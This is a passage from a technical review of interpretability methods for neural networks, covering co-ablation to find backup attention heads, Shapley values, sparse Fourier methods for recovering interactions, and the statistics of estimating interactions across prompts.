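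$$\big[D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S)\big] - D(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

With two primary units, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the right-hand side is $I(u,s_1) + I(u,s_2) + I(u,s_1,s_2)$. It has seven terms with three primary units and 1,023 with ten, but the left-hand side always contains only three values of $D$. The identity is exact and holds for each logit separately.

This saves so many runs because it gives only the total. The total doesn't show whether a backup covers for one primary unit or for several, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. They cancel in the toy network if neurons 1 and 3 form the primary set. Neuron 2 has an interaction of 3 with neuron 1, 0 with neuron 3, and −3 with both together. The total is 0, so neuron 2 looks irrelevant. With only neuron 1 in the primary set, the total is 3, and neuron 2 is easy to identify as neuron 1's backup.

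On the name task, the higher-order terms seem to matter little for the ranking. A ranking that used only the pairwise interactions with each of the three name-movers was almost as good at finding the documented backups, but it took 567 runs, about twice as many.

### Does it find the known backups?

The researchers tested the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5. On the name task, CoAx scored 0.941 and the ordinary single-ablation ranking scored 0.603. Among the measures based on single heads in the intact model, a gradient estimate designed to reduce the distortion from self-repair did best, at 0.665.

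The most informative control removed the same primary set but ranked heads only by their effect after the removal. It scored 0.758, because heads that were already important stay near the top unless their effect in the intact network is subtracted. A gradient method that also compares effects before and after the removal reached 0.938, so most of the improvement seems to come from the comparison rather than from how the effect is measured.

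The backups also depend on which heads are missing. The researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name-movers in damage, change in output and depth. When each of these trios served as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40. LayerNorm does not explain the result either, because holding its divisor fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, CoAx makes many mistakes near the top of its list, because only 8 of the 141 candidates count as backups. Its top eight contained four of them, and its top 20 contained about six. Some of the other highly ranked candidates may be real backups that missed the 2% cut-off.

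A bigger problem is that the labels came from a knockout of the same three heads, which favours any method that compares the model before and after that knockout. A second set of labels therefore used only the intact model. It included heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but have a weak direct effect. CoAx scored 0.983 on these five heads, and single ablation scored 0.444. This is useful support for CoAx, but the comparison is biased against single ablation, which is almost guaranteed to do badly on heads chosen for their weak direct effects.

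The researchers then tested what the selected heads do in two ways. In one test, they added the top eight heads from each ranking to an incomplete circuit and measured its "incompleteness", the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the primary heads. In the other, they removed the primary heads and froze the selected eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't compensate.

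| Heads selected by | AUC | Incompleteness after adding the top eight | Further loss when the top eight can't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.758 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Best intact-model gradient score | 0.665 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Activity correlated with the primaries | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.97 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

CoAx cut the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, but the control that skips the subtraction cut it further. Freezing heads chosen by two other methods also did more damage than freezing CoAx's. The researchers argue that neither result shows which heads are the right ones, because a head can have a large effect without being a missing backup. They prefer to remove the primaries along with either the selected heads or the documented backups, and compare the two logit differences. These were 0.99 apart on average for CoAx,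 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the control. CoAx came closest of the three, but 0.99 is a large gap when the intact difference is 2.57, and it is only modestly smaller than the gap for random heads.

The correlation ranking is a more serious alternative to CoAx because it found the documented backups almost as well without any ablation. It uses only how the size of each head's output varies with those of the primary heads. This is consistent with the first proposition, which covers only measurements of one unit at a time, because a correlation compares heads. But real backups may be easier to detect in an intact model than the perfectly dormant one in the proof.

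### Other behaviours and models

No other circuit has documented backup labels, so the researchers measured repair directly. They removed a primary set from GPT-2 small, froze one other head at its intact output, and recorded the further loss. They repeated this for four types of primary head, with three kinds of prompt each. CoAx's scores had a positive rank correlation with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The consistently positive sign is evidence of a real relationship, but the correlation is too weak to rely on for any particular head.

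They also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7 across the model families. The average drops to about 3.6 without Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a factor of 22.5.

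Random heads are an easy comparison, however. The intact-model gradient score that reached an AUC of only 0.665 on the name task had an average factor of 6.9 here, without removing the primary heads. A method can also score well on this test by finding important heads that are not backups. So CoAx clearly finds important heads in other models, but only the name task gives good evidence that it does better than methods that need less compute.

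### Choosing the primary set

CoAx can find what replaces a set of units only if the experimenter already knows the set, though the choice doesn't have to be perfect. On the name task, one name-mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Removing only part of the set sometimes fails to reveal a backup. If any one of three neurons can keep the score at 1, removing the first doesn't change the effect of removing the second or the third, so CoAx would give both a score of 0. The third stands out only when the first two are in the primary set, but the single effects give an experimenter no reason to choose those two.

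Direct effects can suggest where to start looking for backups. The name-movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing them reduced it by only 0.28, and a gap like that is a sign of self-repair. This method works only for units that write straight to the output, although units that act through later layers can have backups too.

The researchers also experimented on attention heads, not neurons. They ran the same calculation on 96 blocks of MLP neurons, but only to check the implementation. Testing every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately would take about 918,000 runs, or 25 hours at ten runs a second, which is feasible. Measuring the effects may be harder, because a single neuron usually has a much smaller effect than a head. If the neurons that compensate also change from prompt to prompt, as Rushing and Nanda observed, averaging over many prompts could hide most of them.

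## Can interactions be recovered from a sample of subsets?

An experimenter who doesn't know which units to remove can remove them at random. Suppose any one of the three neurons can keep the score at 1. If each run removes each neuron with probability one half, then on average one run in eight removes all three, and the score drops.

Methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Draw random masks.
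2. Run the model with each mask and record the score.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the mask.
4. Check the formula's predictions on new masks.

The simplest formula is an additive one, which gives each unit one coefficient and sums the coefficients of the removed units. If the masks remove units independently, a unit's coefficient estimates the average effect of removing it over random backgrounds. In the example, each coefficient is 1/4, because removing a neuron does damage only when the other two are already removed.

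### Shapley values

That average depends on how many of the other neurons the masks remove. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a team's gains fairly among its members, gives equal weight to every background size:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{D(A \cup \{i\}) - D(A)}{\binom{n-1}{|A|}}$$

An equivalent procedure is to remove all the neurons one at a time in a random order, record how much damage each removal adds, and average over many orders. In the example, only the last of the three removals does any damage, and each neuron comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

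| Chance that each other neuron is removed | Average effect of one neuron | Average interaction of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (intact network) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley, all rates weighted equally | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values of all the neurons add up to $D(N)$, the damage from removing all of them, because each interaction is divided equally among its members. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is therefore the sum of $I(T)/|T|$ over every group $T$ that contains $i$. In the toy network, neurons 1, 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 1.5, 0.5 and 2, so neuron 2, the backup, has a positive value even though its single effect is 0.

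An exact calculation requires all $2^n$ subsets, but sampling random orders gives an estimate. Each order takes about one run per neuron and gives one sample of every neuron's contribution. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. In the example, a neuron's contribution is 1 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 therefore takes about 2,200 orders.

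The Shapley interaction index does the same for pairs. It averages $I_A(i,j)$, the pairwise interaction with background $A$ already removed:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{I_A(i,j)}{\binom{n-2}{|A|}}$$

The usual definition uses gains instead of damage, which reverses the sign. In the toy network, neurons 1 and 2 have an interaction of 3 when neuron 3 is working and 0 when it is removed, so their index is 1.5. Each pair needs four runs per background, so this takes far more computation than sampling single Shapley values.

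Averaging can also hide neurons that single ablation finds easily. Suppose a network answers correctly only when an even number of four particular neurons are working. Removing any one of them breaks the answer, and removing a second repairs it. These effects cancel when averaged over random backgrounds, so each neuron's Shapley value is 0. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of two neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent, as an interaction that the Shapley value takes into account. The formula includes all four combinations of present and absent, but both neurons still get a value of 0.

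### 17,216 filters in an image classifier

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean, and they reduced the computation needed for sampling in two ways.

- They stopped following an order once enough filters were gone that the network had practically failed, and counted all later contributions as zero.
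- They stopped sampling a filter once they could tell with confidence whether it belonged in the top 100. In a smaller network, this alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 11.

The calculation used 3,000 random orders and took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report a total of about 45 million runs, each on 128 images, but 3,000 orders with at most about 1,500 removals each would give at most about 4.5 million. A sweep of single ablations would take 17,217 runs.

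Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. For four image classes, including zebras and dumbbells, Ghorbani and Zou also found that removing filters with high Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing filters with large single effects. This is good evidence that averaging over backgrounds can improve a ranking. But a Shapley value is one number per filter, so it doesn't show which filters a given filter interacts with.

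The method is also called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the score can be a network's entire output instead of one number. If the network generates 32 images of faces, each unit's contribution is also a set of 32 images, with a separate value for every pixel.

### Finding important heads with 100 masks

If only a few units matter, the number of masks can be smaller than the number of units. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this to find important attention heads. They zeroed random sets of heads, balanced so that every head was missing about equally often, and measured the model's accuracy on a task. They then fitted an additive formula with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises nonzero coefficients:

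$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big(y_r - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in M_r}\beta_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |\beta_i|$$

Here $y_r$ is the accuracy with the set $M_r$ removed and $m$ is the number of masks. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the most negative coefficients identify the heads whose removal lowers accuracy most.

The table compares the method with ordinary sweeps of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Each method chose five heads, and the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing them. The five-sweep version removes the worst head after each sweep before starting the next.

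| Task | One sweep (1,024 masks) | Five sweeps (5,120 masks) | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 (100 masks) |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 (200 masks) |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 (200 masks) |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 (100 masks) |

Random masks did about as well as a full sweep on mathematics and code, worse on rhyming, and much better on swearing. The swearing result may be because some swearing heads have backups, which a single sweep can't detect. The mathematics result was somewhat lucky, since three repetitions with 100 masks gave an average drop of 40.6 points.

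The method is less reliable at identifying exactly the same heads as a sweep. With 100 masks on mathematics, it found on average half of the sweep's top two heads and a third of its top five. With 300 masks, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the damage, so the order of the rest matters little.

They assume that the effects of the important heads are roughly additive and treat interactions as noise. Their own comparison suggests that these interactions are partly systematic. Five sweeps did more damage than one on every task, by 3 to 28 points, so the best head to remove next often depends on which heads are already gone.

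A good additive fit doesn't rule out interactions either. Suppose two neurons do the same job, so the score drops only when both are removed. With half the units removed at random, an additive formula explains two thirds of the variation in the score. It gives each neuron a coefficient of one half, although removing either one alone from the intact network has no effect.

### Few terms need few runs

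To recover interactions, the formula needs terms for groups. Any score can be written as a sum with one coefficient for every set of units $T$:

$$F(N \setminus M) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} c_T\,(-1)^{|M \cap T|}$$

This is the Fourier transform of the score. Each term changes sign whenever one more member of $T$ is removed. The coefficients correspond to averages over masks that remove half of the units, so the average effect of unit $i$ is $2c_{\{i\}}$ and the average interaction of $i$ and $j$ is $-4c_{\{i,j\}}$. An experimenter who knows the coefficients can compute every Shapley value and interaction index without further runs.

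There are $2^n$ coefficients, but the number of runs depends mainly on how many of them are large. If exactly one of 64 neurons matters, six well-chosen masks can identify it, because each mask can rule out half of the remaining candidates. In general, if $k$ of $P$ possible terms matter and the masks distinguish them well, the number of runs required is roughly proportional to

$$k \log(P/k)$$

Among 96 heads there are 147,536 single terms, pairs and triples. If 200 of them matter, the formula gives about 1,300 runs, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the masks and the noise. If 1,000 of the 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B matter, it gives about 18,500 runs, before the same multiplication.

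This reduces the number of runs, but not necessarily the work of finding the right terms. A regression on all of Llama's neuron pairs would need a table with 105 billion columns, so practical methods must avoid listing every candidate.

Sparsity also depends on how the experimenter writes the sum. If any one of ten neurons is enough to keep the score at 1, the damage from removing them has a single nonzero interaction $I(T)$, among all ten. The same score has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each equal to plus or minus 1/1,024 except for the constant. The network that needs an even number of working neurons has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant, but it has interactions $I(T)$ of every order. A formula with no interactions above pairs would fit it no better than a constant.

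### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX, a method from 2025, searches for large Fourier coefficients without listing them all. Sparse Fourier transforms generally choose the masks in structured families, so that certain sums of scores each combine a known batch of coefficients. If a batch contains only one large coefficient, comparing a few related sums identifies it. The algorithm subtracts that coefficient and repeats the search on what is left.

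SPEX can handle about 1,000 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five units out of 100. There are about 75 million groups of five, so this is far fewer runs than testing every group would take, but it is still a lot of computation for a large model.

The ProxySPEX method adds an assumption about which coefficients are large, and needs about a tenth as many runs for the same accuracy. It has four steps.

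1. Draw masks that keep or remove each unit with equal probability, and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree predicts the score by asking a series of questions such as "Is head 5 working?" Each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, and keep the largest.
4. If it improves predictions on masks left out of the fitting, refit the remaining coefficients to the original scores.

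Calculating the coefficients in step 3 takes no further runs of the model. Take a tree for two units that can replace each other. It first asks whether unit 1 works, and predicts 1 if so. Otherwise it asks whether unit 2 works, and predicts 1 or 0. At each question, half the sum of the two branches goes to the existing terms, and half their difference goes to the same terms with the new unit added. The second question gives a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5 for unit 2. Combining this with the other branch gives

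$$c_\varnothing = 0.75, \qquad c_{\{1\}} = c_{\{2\}} = 0.25, \qquad c_{\{1,2\}} = -0.25$$

The average interaction is $-4 \times (-0.25) = 1$, the correct value for two full substitutes.

Trees work well if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a group comes with large coefficients for smaller groups inside it. A tree is built one split at a time, so it is unlikely to split on a unit that seems useless on its own. This resembles the heredity assumption behind filtering by single effects, but it is easier to satisfy because it concerns averages over random masks. For example, the three interchangeable neurons violate heredity in the intact network, but they satisfy the hierarchy on random masks because their single, pair and triple coefficients are all the same size.

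Butler and colleagues tested the assumption by masking words in film reviews, and words and patches in captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they checked how many of the groups formed by dropping one member were also among the largest. On average, over 80% were. This is good evidence for parts of an input, but it doesn't establish that attention heads or neurons follow the same pattern. The trees did poorly in simulations where ten groups of five interacted and no smaller group had any effect.

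### Interactions among 96 heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They separately studied three blocks of layers, at the start, middle and end of the model. Each block contained three layers, with 96 heads in total. For each block, they drew 5,000 masks and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Each mask took about 1.7 seconds on a single processor, so a block took about two and a half hours.

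They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning, ProxySPEX's choice gave higher accuracy than both an additive Lasso fit's choice and the best of 5,000 random choices. The interactions therefore help predict which heads can be removed together. With only 111 test questions, though, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

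In the fitted formulas, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this may come from the procedure. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer to make up for the missing ones, so if 16 of 32 heads remain, each head's output is doubled. Removing one head therefore changes the contribution of every other head in its layer, which can create an interaction even between independent heads. They also used accuracy as the score, which can make independent contributions look dependent.

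Bair and colleagues later compared ProxySPEX with their additive method on mathematics. ProxySPEX used 500 masks over the 96 heads in the middle block and found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. The additive method used 300 masks over all 1,024 heads and found five whose removal lowered it by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of masks, but its search was easier because both of the main mathematics heads are in the middle block. The result suggests that interaction terms aren't needed to find a few dominant heads. It doesn't test whether the additive method can predict what happens when heads with backups are removed together.

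### What product terms require

*Mechanistic Tomography*, published in August 2026, sets out when interaction terms are necessary at all. Let $a_i$ be the strength of the intervention on unit $i$. With terms for pairs, the response is

$$y(a) = \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\,\Gamma_{ij} + w(a)$$

where $x_i$ is the effect of unit $i$, $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the interaction, and $w$ is whatever the formula misses. Suppose $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ but $\Gamma_{12} = 5$. Changing either unit alone gives no response, because the product $a_1 a_2$ is then zero, and the gradient at the starting point is also zero. Erramilli points out that these measurements would be the same if $\Gamma_{12}$ were 0. Repeating them more accurately can't help, so the experimenter has to change both units together and include their product in the formula.

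The masks must then separate the product from the single effects. If units 1 and 2 are always removed together, then $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 a_2$ are equal in every run, and we can't tell from the data whether unit 1, unit 2 or the pair causes the damage. Masks that are good enough for estimating single effects may therefore be inadequate for pairs. Erramilli recommends testing the formula on new masks that combine the units differently.

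To see how many runs this takes, Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 units. Of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms, only two single effects and two interactions affected the output. Additive formulas explained less than half of the variation on new masks, even when fitted to 256 runs. Sparse regression with product terms found the interacting pairs and predicted new responses accurately after 64 to 72 runs, depending on the strength of the intervention. Testing every pair would have taken 2,016 runs. The formula $k\log(P/k)$ gives about 25, so the constant factor it omits matters in practice.

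This tests the algorithm but not the assumption that networks are sparse, because Erramilli put exactly four terms into the system and its response contained no interactions above pairs.

### How many units should a mask remove?

Masks that remove half of the units are the most convenient mathematically, but a trained network may not work at all with half its units gone. Inception-v3 fails after losing about 10% of its filters at random. A 50% mask would remove about 8,600 filters on average, with a standard deviation of about 66. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the number of units removed clusters around its average like this whenever masks remove units independently at a fixed rate. Practically every 50% mask would therefore produce a failed network, and we could learn almost nothing from the scores about what any filter does.

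Shapley sampling includes subsets with fewer filters removed, but about 90% of the removals in each order take place after Inception-v3 has failed, so Ghorbani and Zou could skip those removals. Their Shapley values mainly measure what each filter contributes while at least 90% of the others are working.

A few essential units can also make many masks uninformative. Bair and colleagues found two heads in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B that each lower accuracy on mathematics by about 81 points when removed alone. If masks removed half of all heads at random, three quarters of them would remove at least one of these two, compared with about a tenth at a removal rate of 5%.

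The disadvantage of light masks is that they rarely remove a whole group. At a removal rate of 5%, one mask in 400 removes a given pair and one in 8,000 removes a given triple. In the parity example with 16 neurons, four copies of each of four bits, removing one neuron lowers average accuracy by about 5 points at a removal rate of 50%. That loss would reach five standard errors after about 1,700 masks if nothing else affected the score. At 10%, the average loss is only 0.05 points, and reaching five standard errors would take about 110,000 masks.

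One compromise is to use dense masks on a small part of the network. Butler and colleagues removed about half of 96 heads but left the other 928 working, so a typical mask removed less than 5% of the model's heads. This keeps the model closer to its normal state, but components outside the masked part can compensate for the removed heads and hide the damage. Training also affects how much removal a model tolerates. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small classifier with random filters switched off, and it could later lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm.

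The collapse of Inception-v3 after losing a random 10% of its filters also casts doubt on sparsity. On average, that 10% includes only three of the 30 most important filters. It takes the loss of about ten of those to halve accuracy, so losing three can't explain a complete failure. Most of the damage must come from many filters with small effects, or from interactions among them. A formula with a few large terms may therefore describe the network well only when few filters are missing.

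Whether an interaction appears also depends on the choice of units, even when the computation is the same. Erramilli studied small transformers compiled from short programs, including one that detects an A followed by a B. An additive formula predicts its output perfectly if the units include the compiler's own detector. With only the current and previous tokens as units, an additive formula explains about half of the variation, and adding one product term makes the fit perfect.

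Finally, a large interaction can make little difference to how well a formula fits the sampled masks. In GPT-2 small, Erramilli measured an interaction of 1.06 between the three name-movers and their eight backups, which is more than the two groups' separate effects combined (0.81). But in a separate test on 239 masks, adding a term for this interaction raised the share of variation explained only from 75% to 77%. Few of those masks removed most of both groups, even though Erramilli had oversampled masks with at least two name-movers missing. A search that kept only the terms most useful for prediction could easily drop this one.

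The best way to check an interaction found by sampling is to ablate the group in the otherwise intact network. Testing 100 pairs and 100 triples takes about 1,000 runs. These runs show whether the interaction exists in the network as trained, or only when many other parts have already been removed.

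## How does the choice of prompts, neurons and subsets change the conclusion?

Repeating an ablation on the same prompt with the same replacement value gives the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. An experimenter can therefore measure the average interaction between two neurons on a set of 100 prompts almost exactly. That average is only an estimate for other prompts, because a different 100 would have given a different average.

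### The standard error of an interaction

A pairwise interaction combines four average scores, and an interaction among $k$ units combines $2^k$. Suppose an experimenter uses a separate random set of $n$ prompts for each average, and the scores vary between prompts with variance $s^2$. Each average then has variance $s^2/n$. The variances of independent averages add up, even when the averages themselves are subtracted, so the interaction has variance

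$$\frac{2^k s^2}{n}$$

If $s$ is 1 logit, the standard error for a pair is 0.5 with 16 prompts and 0.2 with 100. For three units, it is 0.71 with 16 prompts and 0.28 with 100. Liu and colleagues used 16 prompts in one of their tests of pairs. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 16 prompts the experimenter couldn't tell a pairwise interaction of 0.9 logits from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, as it does for Shapley values.

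Most experimenters run the same prompts through all four versions of the network, and then this formula is wrong. An easy prompt tends to have a high score in every version, so the four averages rise and fall together, and most of that variation cancels. The right method is to calculate the interaction separately on each prompt and find the standard deviation $s_I$ of the results. The standard error is then

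$$\frac{s_I}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for an interaction of any order. Here is an example with four prompts.

| Prompt | Intact | Without $i$ | Without $j$ | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The intact scores differ by up to 4 logits, but the interactions only range from 0.3 to 0.5. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.08, so the standard error is 0.04. With four separate sets of prompts that varied as much as these, it would be 1.7. (With so few prompts, a 95% interval has to extend about three standard errors each way instead of two.)

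Pairing the runs helps less when the interaction itself varies a lot between prompts. If $s_I$ is 2 logits, the standard error with 100 prompts is 0.2, the same as in the unpaired example. If the replacement values come from other prompts, the experimenter should use the same values in all four runs, or their variation will add to the error.

Both formulas also assume that the prompts are independent, but researchers often generate thousands of prompts from a few sentence templates. Suppose the average interaction differs between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and prompts within a template differ with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 templates and 100 prompts from each, the standard error is

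$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10} + \frac{1^2}{1000}} = 0.16$$

Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give an estimated error of 0.035. Adding another 1,000 prompts from the same templates would barely reduce the true error, but adding ten more templates would reduce it to about 0.11.

### Interactions that cancel

Suppose two neurons have an interaction of +1 on 50 prompts and −1 on another 50. The average is 0, with a standard error of 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval is correct for the average, but the interaction isn't close to 0 on any prompt. Publishing only the interval would give the impression that the neurons are independent. Reporting $s_I$, which is 1 here, or plotting the 100 values would reveal the problem without further runs.

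Different prompts for the same simple task can produce very different circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts from each of three tasks, written in several templates. For each prompt, they used gradients to score every connection between the model's components and kept the most important ones as that prompt's circuit. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups.

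The number of connections kept can't fully explain this, because the prompts also formed separate clusters when Wu and colleagues compared the complete rankings of connections. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt, but intervening on it in another prompt promoted singular verbs.

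They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This goes further than their evidence, because new templates might mostly reuse the circuits of old ones. But the results are a good reason to doubt an average over mixed templates, which may not describe what the model does on any single template.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models with very few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. In small models trained on code, the circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But in one comparison, the overlap between different tasks increased by a similar amount, so the models may simply have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

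An experimenter can report the interaction for each template separately, but the estimates are less precise. Splitting 100 prompts among five templates leaves 20 in each, which makes the standard errors about 2.2 times as large.

### Units that never reach the shortlist

Testing only pairs among the 20 heads with the largest single effects in GPT-2 small covers 190 of the 10,296 possible pairs, or less than 2%. The missing pairs are also a biased sample, because a backup head may have little effect until another head is removed.

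Suppose the 20 heads include the three primary name-movers and the other 17 are chosen at random. Those 17 would include, on average, about one of the eight documented backups, so the experiment would cover only about three of the 24 pairs that combine a primary head with a backup.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an average precision of 0.098 for the best ranking based on the intact model and 0.557 for CoAx. A random ranking would score about 0.06. Average precision gives more weight than the AUC to the top of a ranking, where a shortlist comes from, so a shortlist from the intact model would leave out most of the backups.

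Testing another 190 pairs, chosen at random from the full 10,296, would give an unbiased estimate of how common interactions are outside the shortlist. This takes about as many runs as the original test and probably won't find any particular backup, but it can show that the shortlist is missing something.

Selection can also make independent neurons appear to interact. Neurons with the largest measured effects are chosen partly because their effects happened to be unusually large on the selection prompts. Suppose two independent neurons each have a true effect of 0.5 but a measured effect of 0.8 on those prompts. Removing both on new prompts will cause damage of about 1.0, so the interaction will appear to be 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. To prevent this, the experimenter has to repeat the single ablations on the new prompts too.

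### Ten thousand tests

If none of the 10,296 pairs of heads interacts, testing each pair at the 5% level gives 515 false positives on average. The actual number could be much higher or lower because the tests aren't independent. Each head belongs to 143 pairs, and the same unusual prompts can affect many pairs.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With a standard error of 0.2 logits, an interaction then has to exceed 0.91 logits to count as significant, instead of 0.39.

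A less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs that pass. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_r \le \frac{r}{m} \times 0.05$$

where $r$ is its position in the list, and accepts every pair up to that point. If 200 pairs pass, the cut-off is about 3.3 standard errors, or 0.66 logits, and about ten of the 200 may be false positives. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but tests that share heads and prompts may not meet its conditions.

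The experimenter can also use the data to estimate how large an interaction could arise by chance alone. They pick a random half of the prompts, reverse the signs of all the interactions on those prompts, and record the largest standardised average among all the pairs. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how extreme the largest value tends to be when positive and negative interactions are equally likely. This method accounts for the dependence between pairs and needs no further model runs.

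A statistically significant interaction isn't necessarily important. Most pairs of neurons in a transformer probably interact at least slightly, because they share normalisation steps and later layers. With enough prompts, almost all of these interactions would be statistically significant, even those of 0.001 logits. A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it also shows how large the interaction could be.

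Correcting for the number of tests doesn't correct the size of the winning estimates. If no pair interacts and the standard error is 0.2, the largest of the 10,296 estimates will typically be about 0.77. On fresh prompts, that pair's expected interaction is 0. If the true interactions are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected value on fresh prompts is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2} \times \text{the first estimate}$$

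where SE is the standard error. With $\tau$ = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, an estimate of 0.8 shrinks to 0.16. Sixteen times as many prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.05, and the estimate would keep 80% of its size. If most pairs don't interact but a few interact strongly, the strongest estimates will shrink less than the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues used 16 prompts to choose 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Ablating those neurons lowered their refusal metric by 64% on the same prompts and by 56.6% on 200 new ones. The new prompts came from a different collection, so selection may not be the only reason for the difference. For the top ten neurons, they report a drop of 1.8% on the 200 prompts but 56.2% in a separate comparison of methods. They don't explain this gap, which is too large to attribute to the usual shrinkage of effects on new prompts.

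### Behaviours missing from the sample

Suppose two neurons have an interaction of 2 logits on one prompt in 200 and none on the rest. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 61% chance of including no prompt where they interact. Every measured interaction is then 0, so $s_I$ and the estimated standard error are also 0, and the experiment appears to prove that the neurons don't interact.

If the sample includes one of the relevant prompts, the average interaction is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, which still looks like no effect. A sample needs about 600 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

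If something never occurs in $n$ random prompts, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about $3/n$. An interaction that never appears in 100 prompts could therefore still occur in about 3% of cases. Even very large samples can miss rare behaviours. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if they were influential together on at least five of about ten million prompts, so rarer behaviours could not form a community.

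Finding rare behaviours by enlarging a random sample takes many runs. Writing prompts for a suspected behaviour takes fewer, but it only helps with behaviours that someone has thought of. The experimenter should analyse these prompts separately, because mixing them with the random sample changes what the average represents.

### How stable are published circuits?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) is the most detailed study of stability. The researchers studied connections between components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. They first measured the exact effect of every connection on individual prompts by replacing its value with the value from an altered prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect.

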